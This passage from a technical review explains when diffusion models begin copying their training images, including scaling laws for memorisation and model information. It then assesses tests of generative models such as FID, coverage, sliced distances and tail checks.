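For a fixed number of training steps, a wider network needs more training images to avoid copying them. But if training stops as soon as the generated images are good, about 310 training images are enough at all three widths.

Larger training sets delay copying even when networks see each image equally often. With batches of 512 images, copying began after the network had seen every image about 150,000 times, whatever the value of $n$, so repetition alone could have explained the delay. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that after the same number of steps all networks had seen each of their images equally often. Copying still began later for larger training sets, in proportion to $n$.

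The evidence on batch size is mixed, however. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found that copying began after nearly the same number of steps with small batches as with the whole training set. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, found that the number of steps before copying began was inversely proportional to batch size, as one would expect if repetition mattered. The experiments used different networks and different ranges of batch sizes, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. All three groups agree that the time before copying begins grows in proportion to $n$ when the batch size is fixed.

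### Why copying takes longer with more data

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay with a simple network whose training they can solve exactly. It has one hidden layer of $h$ neurons with random input weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The error then splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of a matrix that measures how strongly each pair of neurons responds together, averaged over the noised training set. Under gradient descent, each part shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue.

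Suppose that $h$ is much larger than $n$, and $n$ much larger than $d$. The eigenvalues that affect the loss then form two groups. The first has $d$ eigenvalues of order $h/d$, which come from the part of the neurons' response that is linear in the input. All examples share these directions, so the eigenvalues do not depend on $n$. The second group has $n$ eigenvalues, which lie between

$$s^2+v^2\left(\sqrt{h/n}-1\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad s^2+v^2\left(\sqrt{h/n}+1\right)^2 .$$

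Here $v^2$ is the strength of the nonlinear response that remains after averaging over the noise added to an example, and $s^2$ is the strength of the part that varies with the noise. The nonlinear responses to two different examples are nearly perpendicular, so each example has its own direction. Because the matrix is an average over $n$ examples, each direction has weight $1/n$, and its eigenvalue is about $v^2h/n$.

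The network therefore fits the shared linear part first. Bonnaire and colleagues assume Gaussian data, for which the true score is linear, so by then the network has learned roughly the right score. Fitting the individual examples takes about $n/d$ times as long, and the number of neurons cancels out of this ratio. Urfin and colleagues studied the shift from generating new pictures to copying training examples in very wide networks, and they report that a second group studying this shift agrees with their theory. If there are more examples than neurons, the network cannot fit every example exactly, and it does not copy however long it trains.

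Favero and colleagues extended the argument to kernel regression, a method that also describes very wide networks. At low noise, the empirical score contains a narrow region around each training point in which it points towards that point. A network must learn these regions in order to copy, but each contains only $1/n$ of the probability. Favero and colleagues proved that fitting them at noise level $\sigma$ takes a time of at least the order of

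$$\frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}},$$

where $\nu$ depends on how smooth the kernel is. It is 1 for networks that set negative values to zero and 2 for the random-feature network, so fitting the empirical score at a tenth of the noise takes 10 or 100 times as long. Simulations of networks with one hidden layer followed this formula, even when the hidden weights changed substantially during training.

### What a network learns before it copies

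One can stop training when the loss on held-out images begins to rise above the training loss, which Bonnaire and colleagues found happens some time before the first copies appear. Favero and colleagues tested this on a network with about 500 million parameters, trained on 16,384 colour pictures from CIFAR-10. The network had about ten parameters for every pixel value in the training set, ample room to store the pictures. When they stopped training as the losses separated, none of the generated pictures were copies and the FID was 5.4, the best of the run. After 262,144 steps, 1% of the generated pictures were copies. For smaller training sets, the share reached 100%.

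Favero and colleagues also trained a text diffusion model, which fills in hidden characters, on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages of 256 characters each. It too began to copy after a training time proportional to the number of passages.

Training time also affects how closely models trained on separate data agree. Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Early in training, the networks generated nearly the same pictures from the same noise, but their outputs diverged once each network began to copy its own training images.

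But networks trained on separate samples can agree early in training before any of them has learned the whole distribution. Favero and colleagues showed this with the random hierarchy model, the simplified grammar in which learning the rules at level $\ell$ takes about $v\,m^{\ell+1}$ strings. With $v=16$ symbols and $m=3$ rules per symbol, the five levels of their grammar require 144, 432, 1,296, 3,888 and 11,664 strings. A network trained on 1,024 strings learned the two lowest levels. Its output began to obey the rules at the two highest levels only when it started copying its training strings. Until then, two networks trained on separate sets of strings gave nearly the same output.

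Stopping early therefore helps only if the training set is large enough. For a smaller grammar that takes about 4,096 strings to learn, a network trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only by copying. A network trained on 16,384 strings went through a period when fewer than 15% of the strings it generated broke a rule and it had not yet begun to copy.

Marion and Wu found it hard to observe good pictures and copying in the same experiment. Networks trained on very few images soon copied them. With large datasets and standard settings, networks produced good pictures, but copying would have taken unreasonably long to appear. At 300 steps per image, it would take 300 million steps with a million images. Marion and Wu settled on 2,048 to 16,384 pictures from CIFAR-10 and networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters.

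Larger networks and larger training sets both improved the quality reached before copying began, but larger networks copied sooner and larger training sets delayed copying. The ratio of parameters to examples therefore cannot explain both quality and copying, since adding parameters and adding examples change that ratio in opposite directions. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also gave better pictures before copying. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled why models trained on large datasets rarely copy. They see the open question as what a network learns before it would start to copy.

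In a typical run, their FID measurements unexpectedly fell, rose and then fell again, whether they compared the generated pictures with training images or test images. They examined the loss separately at different noise levels but found no explanation, and similar experiments on ImageNet did not show the effect. A network can thus have a low training loss and still generate a distribution far from the true one, so the loss alone is not a reliable guide to when to stop training.

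### Networks too small to copy

With enough training time, the network's capacity limits how much it copies. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) studies this limit using data from $K$ well-separated Gaussian clusters. The model is the ideal denoiser for a mixture of $M$ Gaussians, with centres and a shared variance learned by gradient descent. It can represent the true distribution exactly when $M=K$, and it becomes the empirical score when $M=n$, the variance is zero and the centres are the $n$ training samples.

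Buchanan and colleagues proposed that the trained model ends up memorising if that gives a lower training loss than the truth does. To find where this happens, they compared the true denoiser with one that simply stores $M$ of the $n$ training examples. Let $c$ be the variance of each cluster. At all but very high noise levels, the exact fit has almost no error on its own training set, while the true denoiser has an error per coordinate of

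$$\frac{c\,\sigma^2}{c+\sigma^2}.$$

The storing denoiser makes almost no error on the examples it has stored. For any other example it returns stored points from the same cluster, which gives an error between $c$ and $2c$ per coordinate. Its average error is therefore $C(1-M/n)\,c$, with $C$ between 1 and 2. The two errors are equal when

$$\frac Mn=1-\frac1C\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{c+\sigma^2}.$$

With $C=2$, the storing denoiser has lower loss than the true denoiser at $\sigma^2=c$ once it holds 75% of the training set. At $\sigma^2=c/9$ it must hold 95%, because the true denoiser makes smaller errors there. The overall crossover depends on the weight on each noise level, but it is always a fixed fraction of $n$.

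In experiments, models switched from generating new samples to copying training samples at about $M=0.8\,n$, whatever the dimension or the number of clusters. Buchanan and colleagues chose the weights to match the transitions they had observed, so the 0.8 is partly fitted. With the same weights, they then predicted the transition in other settings to within one or two components. They saw a similar switch with randomly coloured images of clothes.

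A deep network doesn't store examples one by one, so the fraction 0.8 probably doesn't apply to it. The comparison of losses also leaves out training time, which kept the 500-million-parameter network from copying. Buchanan and colleagues mention that duplicates in the training set also influence copying. The kernel argument suggests that a network should begin to copy an image about ten times sooner if it occurs ten times, because the image then has ten times the weight.

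### New pictures that keep coming back

There is an intermediate stage between copying and generating varied new pictures. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, trained diffusion models on increasingly large subsets of four image collections and searched for near-duplicates of the generated pictures, both in the training set and in the rest of the model's output. At the transition, many generated pictures matched no training image but appeared repeatedly in the output. One example was a shirt with a single sleeve, from a model whose training set had many shirts with two sleeves or none.

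Pham and colleagues call these pictures spurious states, a term from the theory of associative memory. Such a memory stores patterns as low points of an energy function, and when it holds too many, new low points appear that match none of them. Two training points at $-1$ and $1$ show how this can happen. When the noise $\sigma$ is below 1, the noised density has a peak near each training point, but when it is above 1, the only peak is at 0, where there is no training point. A network that smooths the empirical score can similarly make the sampler keep returning to a point between training examples.

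The number of copies fell as the training set grew, while the number of spurious pictures rose to a peak at the transition and then fell. A model that produces only a limited set of new pictures would therefore pass a test for copies alone.

### How much a sample reveals about the training set

A more general measure is how strongly the learned distribution depends on the training set. Suppose someone trains many models on independent training sets, picks one model at random and generates a picture from it. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) defines the model information $I$ as the mutual information between the picture and the choice of model. It measures how much one picture reveals about which training set produced it. $I$ is zero if all models generate the same distribution and infinite if each copies its own training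 set, although adding a little noise to the pictures makes it finite.

Write $\hat p$ for the distribution that a model generates and $\bar p$ for the average of these distributions over all training sets. The model information is the average KL divergence from $\hat p$ to $\bar p$, and

$$\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,p)=I+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,p).$$

The first term on the right is a variance and the second a bias. Like cross-split agreement, model information measures only the variance.

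Mutual information is usually very hard to estimate in high dimension, but here it follows from differences between denoisers. If $\hat f$ is a model's denoiser and $\bar f$ the ideal denoiser for $\bar p$, then

$$I=\int_{\sigma_{\min}}^{\infty}\mathbb E\,\|\hat f(y)-\bar f(y)\|^2\,\sigma^{-3}\,d\sigma ,$$

where $y$ is a noised picture from the model and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the noise left on the pictures. This is the integral from the KL bound for diffusion models, with the average distribution in place of the truth. The denoiser $\bar f$ is a weighted average of the individual models' denoisers, and each weight is the probability that $y$ came from that model.

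Pai and colleagues trained four models for each setting. They used two to approximate the average over all training sets and the other two to generate the pictures. If they had used the same two models for both, the estimate could not have exceeded $\log2$ nats, even for models that only copy. Using so few models makes the estimate too high on average, but apparently not by much. On FashionMNIST, estimates from four models averaged 7% higher than those from ten.

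### A scaling law from groups of coordinates

To predict how model information falls with $n$, Pai and colleagues started from the Gaussian model that uses the sample covariance. When $n$ is above $d$, this model's information is nearly the same as its KL divergence from the truth, about $d^2/(4n)$. When $n$ is below $d$, each direction missing from the training set adds a large constant to the information. The change at $n=d$ is sharp, but in trained networks they found that it was gradual, spread over more than a tenfold range of $n$.

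They therefore imagined that the coordinates form independent groups of different sizes. A group of $d_z$ coordinates stops memorising at $n=d_z$, so small groups stop early and large ones late. They assumed that the logarithm of the group size has a normal distribution, which gives

$$I(n)\approx F+k\,\mathbb E_z\left[d_z\,J\!\left(\frac n{d_z}\right)\right],\qquad d_z=n_c\,e^{\omega z}.$$

Here $J$ is the Gaussian model's information per coordinate, $z$ is a standard normal variable, and $\omega$ sets the width of the transition. The critical size $n_c$ is the training set size at which a typical group stops memorising. For $n$ far above $n_c$, each group contributes about $d_z^2/(4n)$, so the second term falls as $1/n$. The floor $F$ is there because models trained on the same data still start from different random weights, and because the estimate is slightly too high.

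The law has nine adjustable parameters, since $F$, $k$ and $n_c$ vary with model size. Nobody has identified such groups in a real network. The noise left on the pictures should determine the constant for missing directions, but the fitted value was about three times the expected one. Fixing the constant at the expected value doubled the typical error. The Gaussian model therefore supports the shape of the curve better than it supports the interpretation of the parameters.

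### The law on ImageNet

Pai and colleagues tested the law with U-Nets of four sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, trained on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. The fitted critical size rose from 350 pictures for the smallest network to 836 for the largest. When the training set was about a quarter of the critical size, half the generated pictures were copies. When it was slightly larger than the critical size, copying had almost stopped. Between 4,000 and 40,000 pictures, the information above the floor fell nearly as $1/n$, with measured exponents between $-0.91$ and $-1.02$.

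The critical size was roughly proportional to the network's width. Pai and colleagues attribute the increase to capacity, but training time could also explain it. All networks given up to 6,300 images were trained for 10,000 steps. Under the rules that Bonnaire and colleagues found, the number of images at which copying stops after a fixed number of steps is also proportional to width. Training the same networks for longer would help separate the two explanations, because the critical size should rise if training time is the limit.

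The critical size also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, whose images have a quarter as many pixels, it was about 2,380 for the largest network.

FID did not improve steadily with more data. On CIFAR-10, the largest network had an FID of 30.6 with 710 training pictures, when 61% of its output was copies. With 2,900 pictures it had almost stopped copying, but its new pictures were blurred and FID rose to 89.2. FID then fell to 23.1 with 6,500 pictures and 7.8 with the full 50,000. Judged by FID alone, the network trained on 710 pictures looks better than the one trained on 2,900, even though it copied far more.

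Pai and colleagues tested how well the law extrapolates by fitting it to the three smaller ImageNet networks and predicting the results for the largest. They predicted copying and FID from regressions on the law's output. In the last row, both the model size and the training set size are beyond the range used in the fit.

| Training pictures | Model information (nats), predicted and measured | Share of copies, predicted and measured | FID, predicted and measured |
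|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 42,600 and 41,700 | 22% and 17% | – |
| 630 | 31,700 and 20,100 | 3.3% and 2.7% | – |
| 4,000 | 1,219 and 1,098 | 0 and 0 | 58.2 and 59.9 |
| 100,000 | 247 and 240 | 0 and 0 | 37.2 and 33.3 |
| 250,000 | 235 and 221 | 0 and 0 | 33.5 and 28.5 |

At 250,000 pictures, the measured information was within 7% of the prediction and FID was within 15%. The information result mainly tests the floor, because at that size only a few nats of the prediction depended on the number of training pictures. Networks trained on all 1.27 million pictures still gave an estimate of 218 nats. For FID, a plain regression on the logarithms of training set size and parameter count did almost as well as the law. Over five training set sizes up to 100,000, the regression's typical error for the largest network was 7.0%, compared with 6.6% for the law.

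The information above the floor measures how much the choice of training set still matters after copying stops. For the largest network, it was about 880 nats at 4,000 pictures. If it kept falling as $1/n$, it would reach one nat at between two and four million pictures.

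## Testing whether a learned distribution is the true one

Someone testing a trained model usually has three sets of examples: the training set, a held-out set from the same source, and samples from the model. The true density is unknown, so every test must use finite samples. Testing therefore has its own sample complexity, which is the number of samples needed to tell a good model from a bad one.

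### What a comparison of two samples can detect

The obvious test, computing the Wasserstein distance between generated and held-out examples, can give a score well above zero even for a perfect generator, because a sample approaches its own distribution slowly in high dimensions. With a million examples in each set, a perfect generator would still score at least 0.29 on the 20-dimensional cube, since two independent samples are on average at least as far from each other as either is from the true distribution.

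An approach that needs fewer examples is to fix a list of $K$ test functions with values between 0 and 1, and compare their averages on the two sets. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of the $K$ averages over $n$ held-out examples differs from its true value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 95% confidence, testing one function takes about 18,400 examples and testing a million takes about 87,500, whatever the dimension. However, the test can't detect a difference between the distributions that leaves the average of every function unchanged.

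The tester can also train a classifier to tell generated examples from real ones. If the classifier is right with probability $a$ on a balanced set of fresh examples, the total variation distance is at least $2a-1$. If the classifier fails, that is much weaker evidence that the distributions are close, because a better classifier may exist. For the Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates and 100,000 training examples, the ideal classifier almost never makes a mistake, but it is a quadratic function with 8.4 million coefficients that the tester would have to estimate from samples.

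Copying is especially hard to detect by comparing a model's outputs with held-out data. Suppose a model picks one of its $n$ training examples at random each time. A batch of $m$ outputs contains a repeat with probability about $m^2/(2n)$, which is 0.5% for 100 outputs and a million training examples. Without repeats, the batch has exactly the same distribution as 100 genuine examples, so no such comparison can detect the copying. The tester needs either the training set or enough outputs to see repeats.

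### Copies and repeats

A tester who has the training set can find the training example nearest to each output. Bonnaire and colleagues used a one-third rule, counting an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second-nearest. Marion and Wu counted an output as a copy if its cosine similarity to some training image exceeded 0.6 in the features of a network built to detect copied images. Either check needs few outputs. If none of 3,000 is a copy, the rate of copying is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The one-third rule can miss copies of images that have near-duplicates in the training set, because the second-nearest image is then about as close as the nearest.

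The frequency of repeats in a model's output gives a rough estimate of how many different pictures it can produce. Arora and Zhang proposed this test for GANs in 2017, based on the birthday paradox. If half of all batches of 400 pictures contain a near-duplicate, the repeat rate matches that of a model with about 115,000 equally likely pictures. A few very frequent pictures can produce the same repeat rate, even if the model also generates millions of rarer ones. The test also does not measure whether the pictures occur in the right proportions.

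### Held-out loss and biased generalisation

Held-out loss is the training loss averaged over examples the model has not seen. With the right weights on the noise levels, it can rank two diffusion models by their bounds on the KL divergence, because the unknown minimum of the loss is the same for both and cancels in the comparison. It doesn't measure how far either model is from the true distribution.

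Practitioners often stop training when the held-out loss reaches its minimum. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, found that by then the model may already depend heavily on its own training examples. They trained 15 diffusion models on sets of 1,024 greyscale faces, 32 pixels wide, and compared the faces that pairs of models generated from the same noise. Agreement peaked early and then declined, while the held-out loss kept falling for much longer. Near the minimum loss, the two models' faces could differ markedly and resemble their nearest training images. The one-third rule did not detect this, because the average copying rate stayed below 0.001 throughout.

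Both trends can occur together because the loss includes bias and variance, while agreement reflects only variance. Late in training, the network learns fine details partly from chance features of its training set, which increases variance but reduces bias by a larger amount.

To check this against a known distribution, Garnier-Brun and colleagues used a grammar that generates strings of 16 symbols and whose ideal denoiser they could compute exactly. They added noise to a string, had the model restore it, and counted how many symbols matched the original. At the minimum of the held-out loss, a model trained on 12,000 strings restored its training strings more accurately than new ones, while at an earlier checkpoint there was no measurable difference. Yet the later model was closer to the ideal denoiser on new strings. The effect was stronger with 5,000 training strings and negligible with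 70,000.

Stopping training at the minimum of the held-out loss is thus reasonable for someone who wants the smallest KL divergence, but it does not protect the privacy of people whose pictures are in the training set. A more sensitive privacy test compares the outputs' distances to the training set with their distances to an equally large held-out set. If the outputs are systematically closer to the training set, the model is biased towards the training examples, even if it copies none of them.

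Loss can also favour a model that misses structure. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, the data contain a visible factor and a hidden one that is uncorrelated with it. In the main example, the hidden factor is positive when the visible one is large in magnitude and negative when it is small. An autoencoder with a single neuron compresses each example to one number and reconstructs the example as a point on a fixed line. The closest point on that line is the example's linear projection, so no nonlinear network of this kind can have a lower loss than the best linear one.

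In simulations with 2,000 coordinates, the linear network had the lowest held-out loss but classified examples by the sign of the hidden factor no better than chance. Several nonlinear networks classified them much more accurately. Among these, a network with the ReLU activation function had a higher loss than one with ELU but was more accurate when data were plentiful. This mismatch between loss and accuracy depends on restricting the networks to one neuron. An unrestricted denoiser has the lowest expected loss when it matches the true distribution, including the hidden factor. Even then, a single factor may change the loss too little to notice.

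### Fréchet Inception distance

The most common score for image models is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). Inception, an image-recognition network, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers called features. The tester computes the mean and covariance of the features for real pictures and for generated ones. FID is the squared $W_2$ distance between two Gaussians with these means and covariances, which is the closed formula for centred Gaussians plus the squared distance between the means. Real features are not Gaussian, so two different distributions can have an FID of zero.

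FID also has a finite-sample bias, because sampling noise makes the estimated covariance differ from the true one, and any such difference tends to raise the score. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) measured this bias in a version of FID that uses features from a radiology network. For the same model and pool of images, the score was 12.3% higher when computed from 150 images than from 600, and 25.1% higher when computed from 60. A kernel-based score, which compares averages of a similarity function over pairs of images, showed no such inflation. Rare groups of patients have the fewest images, so comparing raw FID scores would make the model look worse on those groups than it is.

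Using the same number of pictures for every model does not solve the problem, because the bias depends on the model. This is the main point of *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019). For example, suppose the 2,048 features are independent with variance one, and the tester knows the true distribution but has only 10,000 generated pictures per model. A perfect model gets an average score of about 107.9. A model whose features all have a standard deviation 3% too small has a true FID of 1.8, but its average score is about 106.5. Its features vary less, so its sampling noise is smaller, which lowers the score by more than the error raises it. With 10,000 pictures, any model up to about 5% too narrow gets a better average score than the perfect one. With 50,000 pictures, this is true only of models up to about 1% too narrow.

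*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructed cases in which the usual estimate of FID ranks two models in the wrong order, and proved that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. For a large number of pictures $n$, the bias is approximately $a/n$, where $a$ depends on the model. Chong and Forsyth's method makes the bias much smaller by extrapolating to infinitely many pictures. In the simplest version, the tester splits the pictures into one third and two thirds, then subtracts the smaller part's score from twice the larger part's score. The two bias terms are $2\cdot\frac{3a}{2n}$ and $\frac{3a}{n}$, so they cancel whatever $a$ is.

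*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives how many samples each method needs when the features are exactly Gaussian with bounded means and covariances and the tester knows the real distribution. The table gives these sample sizes for a fixed error, up to constant factors.

| Method | Growth with the number of features $d$ | For $d=2{,}048$ |
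|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate | $d^2$ | 4.2 million |
| Extrapolation that cancels $1/n$ | $d^{3/2}$ | 93,000 |
| Extrapolation that also cancels $1/n^2$ | $d^{4/3}$ | 26,000 |
| Direct estimate of each correction term | $d$ | 2,048 |

No method can reduce the number of examples in the last row by more than a constant factor. Estimating this one distance takes fewer examples than learning the Gaussian itself in total variation, which takes on the order of $d^2$.

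For real features the true FID is unknown, so Chen and colleagues tested seven ImageNet models against reference values from 300,000 pictures. With Inception features, direct correction had the lowest average error at 50,000 pictures. The second-order extrapolation was as accurate with 10,000 pictures as the simpler extrapolation was with 50,000. In some settings the usual estimate was still noticeably too high at 300,000.

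Removing the bias doesn't make FID sensitive to copying. Marion and Wu found almost no difference between a model's FID against its training images and against test images, even as the model went from generating new images to copying its training images. The square root of FID is a distance, so by the triangle inequality, a model's distances to the two sets cannot differ by more than the distance between the sets, which is small. They found the same for a sliced Wasserstein distance between features.

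FID can even get worse when a model stops copying. Pai and colleagues measured this increase in FID on CIFAR-10, and it also appeared on ImageNet.

### Precision, recall and coverage

FID penalises unrealistic pictures and missing kinds of pictures in a single number, while precision and recall measure the two faults separately. The tester draws a ball around every real example, with a radius equal to the distance to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. *Enhancing Stability in Training Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks via Selective Data Matching* (2021) defines precision as the share of generated examples that fall inside at least one of these balls, and recall as the share of real examples that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated examples.

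In high dimension the balls are so large that precision can fail completely. With 1,000 real points on a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions and $k=5$, the balls have a radius of about 1.36. Generated points on a concentric sphere of radius 0.9 are typically 1.35 from a real point, so each lies inside most of the balls and precision is 1, although the two spheres never touch. At radius 1.1, the typical distance is 1.49 and precision is 0.

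*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) identified other failures, including sensitivity to outliers and low scores for two identical distributions. It proposed replacing recall with coverage, the share of real examples whose ball contains at least one generated example. If the model is perfect and both sets are the same size, each of a real example's nearest neighbours is equally likely to be real or generated. The ball contains no generated example only if the nearest $k$ are all real, which has a probability of about $2^{-k}$. With $k=5$, a perfect model scores 0.97 in any dimension. A model that misses a well-separated cluster with a tenth of the probability scores about 0.87.

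A model that copies a large training set also scores 0.97 against held-out data. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such metrics, including density and coverage, on 14 kinds of simple check with known answers. In one, the model gradually loses nine of ten clusters. In another, real and generated points fill two cubes that share a fifth of their volume, and the metrics should settle near 0.2 by 1,000 points. Every metric failed many of the checks. A good score is therefore weak evidence of a good model, but a sharp drop in coverage is still worth investigating.

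### Projections

Sliced distances reduce the problem to one dimension. The tester projects both sets of samples onto many random lines, computes the distance on each and averages the results. On a single line the empirical distribution converges quickly, so the ambient dimension matters little. But a difference along a single direction barely shows up on most random lines. If the data have 4,096 coordinates and a factor adds a variance of 4 along one direction, it adds only about 0.001 along a typical random line.

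The maximum-sliced distance instead uses the line along which the two distributions differ most, and the search for that line picks up differences due to chance. For two sets of 100,000 draws from the same standard Gaussian, half the largest difference in variance is about 0.29, although the true distance is zero. If one set has an extra variance of 0.5 along one direction, the result is only about 0.35.

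The tester can fix this by finding the worst line with half of each set and measuring the difference on the other half. For identical distributions, the measured difference is zero on average, with a standard error of about 0.0045. With the factor, the difference is about 0.1. The search still has to find the factor approximately, so this method also has a recovery threshold.

### Heavy tails

Some errors remain however large the training set is. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, studied networks that turn Gaussian noise $z$ into data. Any network $f$ of finite size with finite weights and the usual activation functions is Lipschitz: a change in the input changes the output by at most $L$ times as much. They proved that along any direction $u$ the output then satisfies

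$$\Pr\big(|u\cdot(f(z)-\mathbb E f(z))|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-t^2/C^2},$$

where $C$ is proportional to $L$ and does not depend on the number of noise coordinates. Probabilities of extreme values therefore fall at least as fast as for a Gaussian. A version of the theorem covers diffusion models.

Several GANs and a diffusion model trained on 10,000 draws from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution generated samples that matched its centre well but contained no outliers. The distribution's tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and about six of 10,000 draws exceed 1,000 in either coordinate. A GAN trained on 4,096 days of returns of two American stock indices reproduced the correlation between the indices but generated too few extreme days.

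The theorem rules out an exact match for a fixed network but allows a small Wasserstein distance. It does not bound $L$, so a network with large weights could match heavy tails over the range of any finite data set. The theorem matters little for photographs, because pixel values are bounded, but it matters a great deal for financial risk, and tests that focus on typical samples will miss errors in the tails. A direct check is to count how often generated values exceed a high threshold. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within about 10% takes 100,000 real examples.

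### A guarantee about measured accuracy

Thompson (2025), in *How Much Data Is Enough?*, asks when a measured error is reliable everywhere and not just on average. Thompson starts from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a 1950s result about a single number measured on each example, such as brightness. For any distribution, with probability at least $1-2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, the share of $n$ examples below a threshold is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability at all thresholds at once. Achieving $\varepsilon=0.01$ with 95% confidence again takes about 18,400 examples.

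Thompson extends the idea to classifiers built from vision-language models, which match pictures to written descriptions. Each of $N$ diseases has a text prompt, which the model represents as a vector. The paper assumes that these vectors lie in a space of low dimension $d'$ and that the score being measured changes by at most $L$ times the change in a prompt. Covering the space of prompts with small balls and controlling the error at their centres gives a sample size of the order of

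$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(Nd'\log\frac L\varepsilon+\log\frac1\delta\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With this many examples, the measured score of every possible choice of prompts is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. For ten diseases, $d'=20$ and $L=10$, the first term is about 92,000 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 424,000 for $\varepsilon=0.05$, leaving out an unspecified constant. Thompson puts typical medical collections at 100,000 to 200,000 images and concludes that training on them can be justified.

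The theorem supports less than that. It treats each picture's representation as fixed, so it applies to choosing prompts for an existing model but not to training a new one. It holds uniformly over prompts, but each score is an average over patients, which can hide large errors in a small subgroup unless the tester measures that subgroup separately. The formal definition allows prompts anywhere on the sphere of vectors, where the bound would depend on the ambient dimension, so the stated result needs the low-dimensional restriction. Most importantly, the theorem bounds the error of a measurement on a classifier, not the distance between a learned distribution and the true one. The paper includes no experiments.

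### One model under several tests

The tests can disagree on the two-cluster data with the weak factor ($b=0.5$). Here $d=4{,}096$, and the model is a Gaussian fitted to $n=3d=12{,}288$ examples, which is too few for the factor to appear.

| Test | Result | If the model were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity to a training example | 0.074 | 0.064 |
| Agreement of two models on separate data | above 0.9 | 1 |
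| Error in variance along a line chosen in advance | 1.3% | 0 |
| Mean log-density, training minus held-out | 1,024 nats | 0 |
| Overlap of two models' leading directions | 0.01, as for random directions | 1 |
| Clusters named correctly from the leading direction | 50% | 76% |

The model easily passes the copying test, since a copy would have a similarity of 1. It also does well on agreement and on lines chosen in advance. Its samples are slightly more similar to training examples than to an equally large held-out set, which is a mild form of the bias that Garnier-Brun and colleagues found in diffusion models. The gap in log-density reveals severe overfitting, but it does not reveal that the factor is missing.

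Only the last two tests show that the model's main direction is unrelated to the clusters. The cluster test also takes the least effort for anyone who has labels, since 100 labelled examples give a standard error of about five percentage points. Maillard and Goldt warn that such a model can produce good samples and still be misleading as a scientific model.

### Which tests to run, and in what order

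It makes sense to start testing a sampler with checks that can rule it out or make later scores meaningless. Checking for copies comes first, because a model that copies its training examples can do well on FID and coverage. For every distance, the tester should also compute the score between two sets of real examples of the same size, which shows what a perfect model would get.

| Order | Test for a sampler | Claim that a good result supports |
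|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distances to training and held-out examples | The outputs do not favour the training set, in the features compared |
| 2 | Repeats within the output | The model produces at least roughly this many different outputs |
| 3 | Held-out loss against rival models | The model has a smaller bound on its KL divergence than its rivals |
| 4 | Bias-corrected FID or a kernel score | The features have nearly the right mean and covariance, or the right kernel averages |
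| 5 | Coverage, and the proportions of known groups | The model has not lost a large known group |
| 6 | Agreement between models trained on separate data | The choice of training sample matters little |
| 7 | Tail counts and any statistics the user needs | Those statistics are right to within the measured error |

The agreement test comes late because it requires training a second model, and each model gets at most half the data. Someone who needs samples for only one purpose, such as estimating an average, can skip the tests between the first and the last.

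Researchers who use a generative model to support a specific scientific claim should test that claim first. If the claim is about a hidden factor, they should estimate the factor separately from each half of the data and check whether the two estimates overlap more than they do in a control without the factor, such as images with scrambled phases. Greater overlap supports the claim that the factor is a reproducible feature of this data source, although two models can share the same error. If the overlap is no greater, the test is inconclusive, because the full data set may have enough samples to recover the factor even if each half does not.

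The next step is to add artificial factors of known strength to the real data and repeat the whole procedure. The weakest one it recovers gives the detection limit, which should be near $b=\sqrt{d/n}$ for a flat spectrum. Without this limit, failing to find a factor is not evidence that none exists. Labels or measurements not used in training can then show whether a factor found in the original data means what the researcher thinks it does, and data from another laboratory or population can show whether it exists elsewhere. The sampler tests come after these and matter only if the researcher plans to use generated data.
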